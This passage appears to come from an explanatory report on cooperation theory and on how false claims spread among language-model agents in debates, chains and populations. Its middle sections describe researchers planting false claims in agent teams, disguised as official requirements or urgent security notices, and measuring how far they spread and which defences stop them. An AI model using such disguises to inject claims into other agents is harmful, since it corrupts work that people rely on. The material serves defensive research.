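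If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner averages 2.2 points and the partner 1.6. If the partner always defects, both get 1. A partner that considers only its own payoff should therefore always cooperate, which also maximises the extortioner's lead. An agent trained to maximise its own reward against a fixed extortioner would learn to do the same if the training worked.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin examined in 2013 how such strategies fare in evolving populations. They identified a generous counterpart, which accepts more than its share of any loss. In this game, one version always cooperates after the partner has cooperated and cooperates 20% of the time after the partner has defected. Its average payoff falls short of 2 by twice as much as the partner's does. In long games, the two strategies earn the following averages:

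| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| **Generous agent earns** | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The extortioner outscores the generous agent by 1.67 to 1.33 when they play each other. But an agent earns more by being generous than by extorting, whichever partner it faces. In a population of more than three agents who all play each other, generous agents earn more on average whatever the mix, so imitation spreads generosity. In a population of two, the extortioner earns more, so imitation spreads extortion. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that generous strategies do well in all but the smallest populations.

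Copying whoever earns more spreads selfishness in the common-pool game because over-users share the damage with every restrained agent in their group. The same rule spreads generosity here because extortioners harm each other when they meet, getting only 1 point each, while two generous agents get 2.

### Reputations and neighbours

Many agents rarely meet the same partner twice. Nowak gives simple conditions for cooperation to evolve in several settings. In his notation, a cooperator gives up c so that another agent gains b. The prisoner's dilemma used here has c = 1 and b = 2, plus 1 point that each agent always gets.

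| Route to cooperation | Nowak's condition | With b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity: agents respond to how a partner treated them | The chance that the same two meet again exceeds c/b | More than 1/2 |
| Indirect reciprocity: agents respond to how a partner treated others | The chance of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds c/b | More than 1/2 |
| Network reciprocity: agents interact only with their neighbours | b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours |

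The first condition agrees with the threshold for grim trigger. The third is much harder to meet. It applies to agents that always cooperate or always defect, where cooperation can survive because cooperators form clusters and mostly help each other. With b = 2, even a ring fails this condition, because each agent has two neighbours. With b = 5, agents could have four neighbours on average and still meet it. Sparse connections therefore help cooperation, provided that cooperators stay next to one another, and they also slow the spread of a false claim that needs only one exposure.

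Indirect reciprocity depends on what a reputation records. Suppose A refuses to help B for no good reason, and C then refuses to help A because of it. If D sees only that C refused to help someone, it will treat C as a defector. Punishing A therefore damages C's reputation, and agents learn to leave punishment to others. D can tell C's refusal from A's only if the record includes whom C refused and how that agent had behaved.

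Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that a strict norm of this kind emerged in their evolutionary model. An agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by refusing a good agent or helping a bad one. Even an agent that helps everybody therefore loses its good reputation when it helps a defector. But a bad agent can quickly regain a good reputation by helping a good one.

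### Mediators, contracts and a theorem

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms for making cooperation rational without changing what the agents want. Under repetition, the same agents play again and remember past moves. Under reputation, agents change partners each round but can see how a new partner behaved before. Under mediation, an agent can hand its decision to a third party that has published in advance what it will do. Under a contract, agents agree to pay each other depending on how they act. These payments move points between agents without creating new ones.

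Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. A has to trust the mediator to follow its published rules, but it does not have to trust B.

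A contract can go further. If each agent that cooperates collects 2 points from the other, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. The contract works only if it is enforceable and the agents have something of value to transfer. Tewolde and colleagues note that these conditions are often not met.

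Their theorem covers all four mechanisms. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If a game has an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and every player would prefer some other outcome, such as mutual cooperation, then a suitable mediator or contract lets the players get the preferred outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also make this possible if the chance of another round is high enough. For reputation, the proof also requires complete records, including how past partners had treated their own partners. The resulting equilibrium is subgame perfect, a stricter kind in which the agents would have reason to carry out their threats if they had to.

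Each proof uses a version of grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. With a mediator or contract, this fallback is built into the rules or takes effect when agents reject the proposal.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In a repeated game, if B always defects, A can do no better than to defect too. If B defects without delegating, A gets 1 point whether it delegates to the mediator or defects. If a contract needs both signatures and B refuses to sign, A's signature changes nothing. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can last once agents expect it, but not that they will come to expect it. Agents also have to agree on a mediator or contract, which is difficult if several proposals are similar. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the four mechanisms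 differed greatly in how much cooperation they produced.

Some familiar remedies do not meet even this standard. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defection remains the better choice whatever the other agent does, even if the agents talk beforehand without binding promises, one agent commits to its move first, or a third party recommends moves that the agents are free to ignore. Talk may still help agents find a cooperative equilibrium in games that have one.

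The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs, so repetition or an enforceable contract can equally keep prices high at the two petrol stations from the first section, at the drivers' expense. A designer who adds either one therefore needs to check whether it harms people who aren't players.

### When behaviour changes the payoffs

So far, the payoffs have stayed the same from round to round except in the common-pool game. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, consider an environment that agents improve by cooperating and degrade by defecting, and whose condition in turn changes which behaviour pays. Let n be that condition, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In a full environment, the agents play the usual prisoner's dilemma. In a depleted one, the payoffs of cooperating and defecting are swapped,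 so cooperating earns 1 point more. If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it, and the two processes run on the same timescale, the model becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

Cooperators become more common while the environment's state, n, is below one half, and the environment recovers while they make up more than a third of the population. This produces a cycle in which cooperators spread in a depleted environment and restore it, then defectors spread because defection now brings the higher payoff, and the environment is depleted again. If half the agents cooperate at the start and n is 0.5, the environment swings between 30% and 70% of its full state. If 90% cooperate at the start, it swings between 1.5% and 98.5%. In this symmetric case, the swings stay the same size over time.

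With other payoffs, the swings can either grow or die out, depending on how the advantage of the behaviour with the higher payoff varies with what the other agents do. Two ratios measure this. The first is the advantage of defecting among defectors divided by its advantage among cooperators, when the environment is full. The second is the same ratio for cooperating, when the environment is depleted. If the first ratio is larger, the swings grow and the population spends longer and longer near the extremes. In one example from Weitz and colleagues, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.17, and the swings grow. In another they are 0.33 and 0.63, and the population settles at a steady mix of cooperators and defectors with the environment partly intact.

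In this model, agents can avoid the tragedy only if cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting in a depleted environment, even when everyone else defects. If defecting always has the higher payoff, cooperators die out and the environment runs down completely. The same problem arises when agents in the common-pool game imitate others in their group, because an over-user takes twice as much as its neighbours even from the last remaining units. A rule that gave restrained agents a larger share when the stock was low would remove this advantage.

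In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the speed at which the environment responds does not affect which of these outcomes occurs. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) also covers environments that grow or decay by themselves or have tipping points, and there the outcome does depend on how fast the environment changes relative to behaviour.

Agents in these models respond only to present payoffs and do not remember their partners. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) combines a changing environment with repeated play. In its main example, each of two agents can cooperate by giving up 1 unit of payoff to benefit the other. The other agent receives 2 units if both cooperated in the previous round and 1.2 otherwise. Simulated populations moved to nearly full cooperation under this rule, but they cooperated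 little when the benefit was fixed at either value.

A comparison over three rounds shows why. Suppose both agents use win-stay, lose-shift and start with the higher benefit. If they keep cooperating, each earns 2 − 1 = 1 per round, or 3 in total. If one defects once, it gets 2 in that round. In the next round both defect and get nothing, and in the third they cooperate again at the lower benefit and get 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The defector's total is 2.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With the benefit fixed at 2, the defector would get 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the same as for cooperating. With the benefit fixed at 1.2, it would get 1.4 by defecting and only 0.6 by cooperating. In the changing game, a defector loses both from its partner's retaliation and from the lower benefit when cooperation resumes.

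The timing of the damage affects cooperation, just as timing matters when correcting false beliefs. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated four agents paying into a common fund that the game multiplied and shared out equally. When any defection cut the multiplier to its lowest level in the next round, agents cooperated 90% of the time. They cooperated 68% to 77% of the time when the damage came gradually or late, and only 15% of the time when the multiplier always stayed at its highest level. Protecting agents from the effects of overuse can therefore remove their reason to avoid it.

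Recovery should be possible but not too easy. In a variant of the two-agent game, mutual cooperation at the lower benefit restored the higher benefit only with some probability, and the populations earned the most when that probability was intermediate. If recovery is certain, a defector soon escapes the consequences, and if recovery is very unlikely, a single mistake leaves both agents with the lower benefit for a long time.

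## Experiments: does discussion between language models correct errors or spread them?

Developers often have several language models discuss a question, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. In theory, discussion can just as well spread a mistake, and researchers have found both outcomes in experiments.

### Debates with misinformed agents

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies honest agents that have read something false. The researchers took 1,142 questions from three existing tests: commonsense puzzles in which one of two words fits a gap, moral judgements, and factual questions that require several steps. For each question, the language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, satire and propaganda. This produced 10,278 passages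 in all. The researchers tested the passages on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download.

Giving a single agent a false passage along with the question lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Irrelevant passages and filler text lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, except in one case where it fell by 19. The style of the false passage made little difference. The errors therefore came mainly from agents accepting the false information, and much less from extra text distracting them.

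In the debates, three copies of one model spoke in a fixed order for up to five rounds. None, one, two or all three of them had received the same false passage, without a warning that it might be false. The group's answer was either the result of an anonymous vote or the last speaker's answer in the final round, which the paper calls consensus. The debates were a hard test because they used only passages that two other models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the two-choice tests, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the remaining passages did.

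### What discussion adds to a vote

To isolate the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a baseline, the majority answer from three agents that used the same model but never saw each other's answers. They gave the false passage to the same number of agents in both.

An example with invented numbers shows why the baseline has to match. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time without the false passage and 30% with it, and the agents err independently.

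| Agents that read the false passage | Chance that the majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% |
| 3 | 21.6% |

When one of three agents is misinformed, the other two can outvote it, and the majority is right 74% of the time without any discussion. A debate that reached 74% would therefore not show that discussion corrects errors, even though the misinformed agent alone would reach only 30%. The table also shows that when all three agents are misinformed, the majority is right less often than any one of them would be alone.

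With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the matched vote. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debate ended in a vote. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the matched vote by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote and up to 29 when it ended in consensus. GLM and GPT-OSS gained on all three tests. Llama gained on the moral questions and, when all three agents were misinformed, on the factual ones. On the commonsense puzzles, debate made Llama about 7 points worse. When no agent had read a false passage, debate and voting were about equally accurate.

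On the moral questions, discussion reduced an error when most agents held it but amplified it when only one did. A designer who doesn't know how many agents are misinformed can't predict which will happen. Discussion also only partly corrected the majority's error, since a debate among three misinformed agents still ended 16 to 45 points below a single answer from an uninformed agent. Debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the matched vote.

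### More dissent, not better persuasion

In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent seems to win others over because it disagrees with them more often, rather than because its false passage gives it a good argument. In the first round, it gave the intended wrong answer in 30% to 64% of debates. It then disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, whereas an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer in only 7% to 39%. But when an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed than if it was uninformed.

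If agents switch to the other agent's answer in a fifth of all disagreements, an agent that disagrees with its peers 75% of the time will convert 15% of them, and one that disagrees 20% of the time will convert 4%. In the experiment, agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, and to a given peer's answer 0.03 to 0.15 times.

Becker and colleagues point out that an uninformed agent that dissents usually has the right answer, so this comparison mostly sets wrong answers against right ones. It shows that the false passage did not make its reader unusually persuasive, but it cannot show that true and false answers spread equally easily. True answers had an advantage on the commonsense puzzles. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to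 28% of the corresponding loss. The difference was smaller on the factual questions, and GLM showed none there.

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Each speaker was told to improve the current draft, so the next round started from the last speaker's draft. That may be why its answer spread.

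Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was therefore 6 to 13 points better than consensus on the moral questions and, for GPT-OSS, on the commonsense puzzles too. With three misinformed agents, consensus roughly matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points, perhaps because the last speaker had read the whole exchange and could weigh it.

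### Chains that remove errors and facts

Many agent systems pass work along a chain instead of debating. Studies of these chains seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations, the false or unsupported claims that language models produce, in 500 chains of two or three agents. The chains covered ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original request and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each claim an error score from 0 to 1, based partly on reference facts and partly on a language model's verdict. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy, measured as agreement with the reference facts,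 fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The error score and accuracy can both fall because a later agent may remove true claims along with false ones. Jamshidi and colleagues traced claims from each agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, passed on 21% with the error intact and made 7% worse. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% had been right until the next agent distorted or removed them. A single agent that looked up documents had a higher error score (0.352) than the chain but was also more accurate (81.5%). The chain is therefore better for readers who mainly want to avoid unsupported claims, and the single agent is better for those who want complete facts.

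The rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues counted only how many correct answers were lost. The losses work out at about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite. A silently dropped fact counted as much as a wrong one, whereas the error score of Jamshidi and colleagues treats dropping a doubtful claim as an improvement. The tasks also differed. GPT-3.5 had to rewrite news articles for teenagers or in a humorous tone, for example, and such tasks don't reward checking the facts.

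Part of the improvement along the chains may also come from a change of model. The average error score of all first agents, 0.418, matches the overall average for GPT-5.3 to six decimal places, and the average of all third agents likewise matches that of Llama-3-70B. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third, so the effect of position cannot be separated from that of the model.

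The researchers also ran the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the effect of reading earlier answers from the effect of which model goes last. The two chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, and the two that ended with Llama had 0.263 and 0.271. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.09 worse when it went first and had no earlier answers to read. That is somewhat more than half of the 0.15 drop in the original chains, so reading earlier answers probably helps, but the choice of the last model accounts for much of the rest.

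### Accidental and planted errors

The errors in those chains arose by accident. If the next agent runs on a different model, it may not share the error, in which case it can recognise the false claim from its own knowledge. An error that a researcher plants may be harder to recognise, especially if it concerns something no agent could know.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compares how false claims spread in one system with and without false claims fed in by the researcher. Six agents built on different models answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' answers between rounds. When the researcher fed false claims into one agent, the growth factor for false claims was 1.28. Without this interference it was 1.00, meaning they did not multiply. But only 0.6% of claims were false in the runs without interference, so few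 could have spread. These runs are therefore weak evidence about harder questions, on which the agents would make more mistakes of their own.

A planted claim can spread much further if it looks trustworthy. Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams that included reviewers. Language models are trained to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent was unlikely to question them. A reviewer without access to the real data source could not easily have spotted the mistake.

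Xie and colleagues also sent false claims as ordinary messages, which rarely ended up in the agents' finished work. The main exception was one framework on a set of calculation problems, where 47% did. When the researchers disguised a claim as an official requirement or an urgent security matter, it reached the finished work in 77% to 100% of tasks in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. The same system can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on how the tester presents the error.

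How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it starts. In teams organised around a central agent, a claim that started at the centre reached all agents, while one that started at the edge reached 10% of them in the LangGraph framework and 16% in CrewAI. A claim from the edge can spread only if the central agent accepts it and passes it on. This agrees with the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, in which a stubborn agent did the most damage at the centre of a star-shaped network.

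### Whether anyone can consult the source

In some chains, later agents cannot check what they receive against the source. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. After the researcher had finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

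In one example, the aircraft maker Boeing's cost of goods sold is misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer then approves the report because its numbers and explanations fit together, even though they all depend on one false number.

Singh and Pawar used GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to look for false figures at each stage. A separate program compared the text with reference figures.

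| Output of | False figures GPT-4o flagged | False figures the program flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The detection rate may fall because later agents disguise the false figures or because they leave them out. In a second version of the chain, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, 97% of the false figures were detectably present after the first stage but only 61% in the final report. Much of the decline in detection may therefore reflect figures that had dropped out. But a wrong growth rate can remain in the report after the false figure it was based on is gone, and a search for the figure would miss it. The study does not show how much each cause contributes.

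Stronger models flagged more errors, but they could not see the filing either, so they could judge only whether a figure was plausible. Many wrong figures are plausible. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the models that Singh and Pawar tested on the researcher's output, flagged 87% of the errors. It caught nearly all the false percentages, many of which were implausible, but missed 14% of the false dollar amounts.

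In another experiment, a program compared the agents' figures with the reference figures and told later agents about any corrections. Without any check, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. The share was 58.4% when the program checked only the finished report, and 16.2% when it checked after each of the first three agents.

The results support checking early. The check directly after the researcher caught 75% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 77%. But the experiment does not quite support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The check at the end could only flag errors, with no agent left to correct them, so the small difference between that check and no check at all is probably chance. A fairer test would have let the final check send the report back for revision.

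Correction also had drawbacks. In a third of the cases where the program caught an error, later agents removed the false figure but did not replace it with the right one. The average quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports checked only at the end. The score measured only coherence, so a fluent report built on a false figure could still score well.

### Warnings and records of where claims came from

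The easiest remedy to apply in these studies is a warning. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to every agent's instructions, saying that extra information might be wrong and that the agent should check it against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus, with a clear improvement in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. When one agent was misinformed, the warning added 6 to 10 points in the cases where the other two did not already outvote the misinformed agent.

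When the passage was true or there was no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But with at most 183 questions each, the tests could easily have missed a real loss of a few points. The warning also relies on the model's existing knowledge, so it can help an agent reject a false statement about a familiar subject but would probably do little against a plausible false figure from a company filing.

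Becker and colleagues had a verifier agent list unsupported claims in the discussion before the vote. This changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. The verifier checked the discussion only after the agents had worked out their answers, and it had no source beyond its own knowledge.

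Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy, a record of where each claim came from. Software between the agents splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a new claim follows from these, the software passes it on. If the claim contradicts them, the software returns the message, with the evidence, for its sender to rewrite. Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted count as uncertain, and the system can treat them in three ways. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim.

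| Treatment of uncertain claims | Finished work free of the false claim | Finished work both usable and free of it | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on with a label | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| No record; agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |

The column for usable work is needed because a system can avoid spreading errors by producing nothing. Two other defences that Xie and colleagues tested kept the false claim out of the finished work in 79% and 76% of tasks, but produced usable, uncontaminated work in only 11% and 16%.

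A record alone does not stop a false claim. When the software could no longer block messages but was otherwise unchanged, only 3% of the finished work was free of the false claim, about the same as the 2% without any defence. With blocking restored and checking removed, the figure was 14%. Checking every uncertain claim used nearly three times as many tokens as labelling, but raised the share of usable, uncontaminated work by only 5 percentage points.

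The results were weaker in LangGraph, where 23% of the finished work still contained the false claim when it was presented as an urgent security matter, even with every uncertain claim checked. The checker also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. Where such a knowledge base covers a field poorly, more claims would remain uncertain, and the software would have to either label them and let them through or hold up the work.

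A provenance record therefore means trusting whatever confirms the agents' claims instead of the agents themselves. In Jamshidi's network of six agents, checking claims against outside sources was the most effective single defence, cutting the share of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. But a corrupted verifier did more harm than false claims fed into one agent, with a growth factor of 1.45 compared with 1.28.

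## Experiments: how a population of language models settles on one belief

The agents in those debates and chains read each other's reasoning. In a larger population, an agent often learns only how many others accept a claim. Models of contagion assume a rule for how the agent responds to that number, such as the two-of-three rule described earlier. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured the response instead.

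### The adoption curve

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model can't check such a claim against anything it knows, and the researchers could make the claim less plausible by raising the predicted temperature from 22°C to 35°C or 45°C. In the prompt, they told the agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and asked it to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. They read the model's internal scores for the two words, a for ADOPT and d for DECLINE, and calculated the chance of adoption as 1/(1 + e^(d − a)).

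As the number of endorsing peers rises from 0 to 10, this chance stays near zero at first, then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. This S-shaped curve means that the claim spreads by complex contagion.

The threshold is the number of peers at which the agent has a 50% chance of adopting the claim. For a plausible claim, it was 3 for peers described as professional meteorologists and 9.4 for peers known for spreading rumours. The agent's existing beliefs also affected the threshold. If the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap, the agent needed many more peers to accept a forecast of 22°C. The personality in the agent's instructions could override all these factors. A highly sceptical agent rejected the claim even when all ten peers had accepted it, while a credulous one accepted an implausible claim after one peer endorsed it.

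Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and personality all act through one quantity, how well the claim fits the agent's existing beliefs. Across 27 combinations of the three, a single factor accounted for 98% of the variation in thresholds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent told to ignore its peers has a threshold above ten for every claim, which alone makes the results for different claims look alike.

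The instructions may also partly explain the S-shape. The standard agent was instructed to accept what enough trusted peers accept unless it is clearly false, which nearly describes a threshold. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found the same shape without such instructions. They gave each agent its own earlier yes-or-no answer and the percentage of peers who disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could change when only a minority did. Designers would therefore have to measure the threshold for each model they use.

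### Spread and persistence among 30 agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas next connected 30 copies of the model. In each step, every agent that had not yet adopted the claim saw what share of its neighbours believed it, expressed as a number out of ten, and answered again. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting the claim at each step has a 54% chance of doing so within 15 steps, so the curve for a single question understates the effect of repeated exposure.

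Each agent had six neighbours on average, and 12% of the agents believed the claim at the start. The researchers compared a ring, where an agent's neighbours are mostly linked to each other, with a random network. In 100 runs of each, a forecast of 36°C reached an average of 67% of the agents on the ring and 43% on the random network. With the larger model Mistral-7B, the figures were 83% and 65%. This agrees with the theory that clusters help spread a claim that needs reinforcement. However, the researchers chose a forecast temperature close to the tipping point, where the network's layout can make the most difference. In a related experiment near that point, runs with the same starting conditions ended with either most agents believing the claim or few, so an average can hide two very different outcomes.

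To test persistence, the researchers asked agents that already held the claim whether they would maintain or abandon it. They raised the share of committed believers, agents that never change their minds, from zero to 40% and then lowered it to zero again. Once the group had reached consensus, it stayed there even after the share returned to zero, which is the hysteresis that the theory predicts. The area between the upward and downward curves was nearly four times as large for the implausible claim (0.252) as for the plausible one (0.067), because the implausible claim needed far more committed believers to take hold but was just as secure once everyone held it.

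This result is limited evidence about whether agents can correct a false belief. The experiment removed the committed believers but added no opposition, so each remaining agent still heard that all its peers accepted the claim, and nobody argued against it.

The results also come from two small models giving one-word answers without reasoning, in groups of only 30. A second topic, the next morning's commuting time, gave almost the same results, but the agents could not check that prediction either. Agents that can consult a source might behave quite differently.

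### Conventions with no right answer

A group can also develop a preference that none of its members had. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies this with 24 copies of one model playing the naming game, in which no answer is better than another. Each turn, two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns, and its instructions don't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within 15 rounds.

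Some letters won much more often than others. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of its first turns, consistent with no preference, but in 56.3% of its third turns. After one mismatch, agents almost always switched letters. The bias appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each extra choice of M makes a match on M more likely, and agents almost always repeated their letter after a match. The loop therefore amplifies a bias that does not show up when the model is tested without any history.

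After a group had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models and found that most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is best. The agents may therefore be reproducing published research from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models asked about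 the game believed they were playing against a single partner. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which letter should win, or explain why a few stubborn agents can change it. The reply is convincing about the bias and the reversals, but less so about agreement itself. The dispute matters less to anyone running such agents, since a habit learned from published research would still affect the agents' behaviour.

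### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, started from the naming game and varied the number of agents. With two words and a memory of five turns, an agent's memory has 1,365 possible states. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, and used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, most of them related to social groups.

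In groups of 24, interaction could amplify, create or reverse a preference. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often than their individual preference would suggest. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African". Agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" tended to settle on "gay", although with Llama 3.1 this happened only in groups of six or more. The direction also varied by model. Groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference.

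The larger the group, the more predictable the result. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the simulations gave these figures:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that wins the first few matches by luck can spread to everyone before the bias has much effect. In a large group, lucky wins average out, so the bias determines which word spreads. Simple majority votes show a similar effect. If each voter independently has a 52% chance of choosing M, then M wins the majority 53% of the time with three voters, 90% with 1,001 and more than 99.99% with 10,001.

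The group size above which the outcome was certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents and sees a mixture of outcomes may therefore get the same outcome every time with 1,000. There were exceptions, such as large groups of Llama 3.1 that never agreed on "old" or "young". Flint and colleagues could calculate what a large group would do from the measured responses of a single copy of the model, so developers can look for a bias toward one outcome before deploying the group.

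All these agents were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the agents differ. Networks of 48 agents judged medical statements, such as whether a drug treats a certain illness, over ten rounds. When all the agents had the same model and role, they agreed before hearing from each other, because they had received identical prompts. Giving the copies different roles, such as physician or mathematician, changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how far the group agreed. Using models with different specialised training had a large effect on agreement. Assigning different roles is therefore not a reliable way to get independent opinions. The specialised models were all variants of Llama 3, so models from different companies might differ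 more.

### A liar among the informants

A group that trusts its members too readily is vulnerable to a liar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, and relies on four informants for facts. One informant lies at a fixed rate. The agent gets no warning that any of them might be unreliable, but their reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the others.

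As the liar lied more often, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models. The newer models came closer to the perfect strategy, which is to ignore the liar as soon as two other informants have contradicted it. The informants were scripted and did not react to the agent, so the test measures how well an agent judges its sources, not how a lie spreads through a group.

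### Facts that only one member knows

In Anthropic's second test, groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one member. The members discussed the options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A coin toss would be right half the time, and a single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

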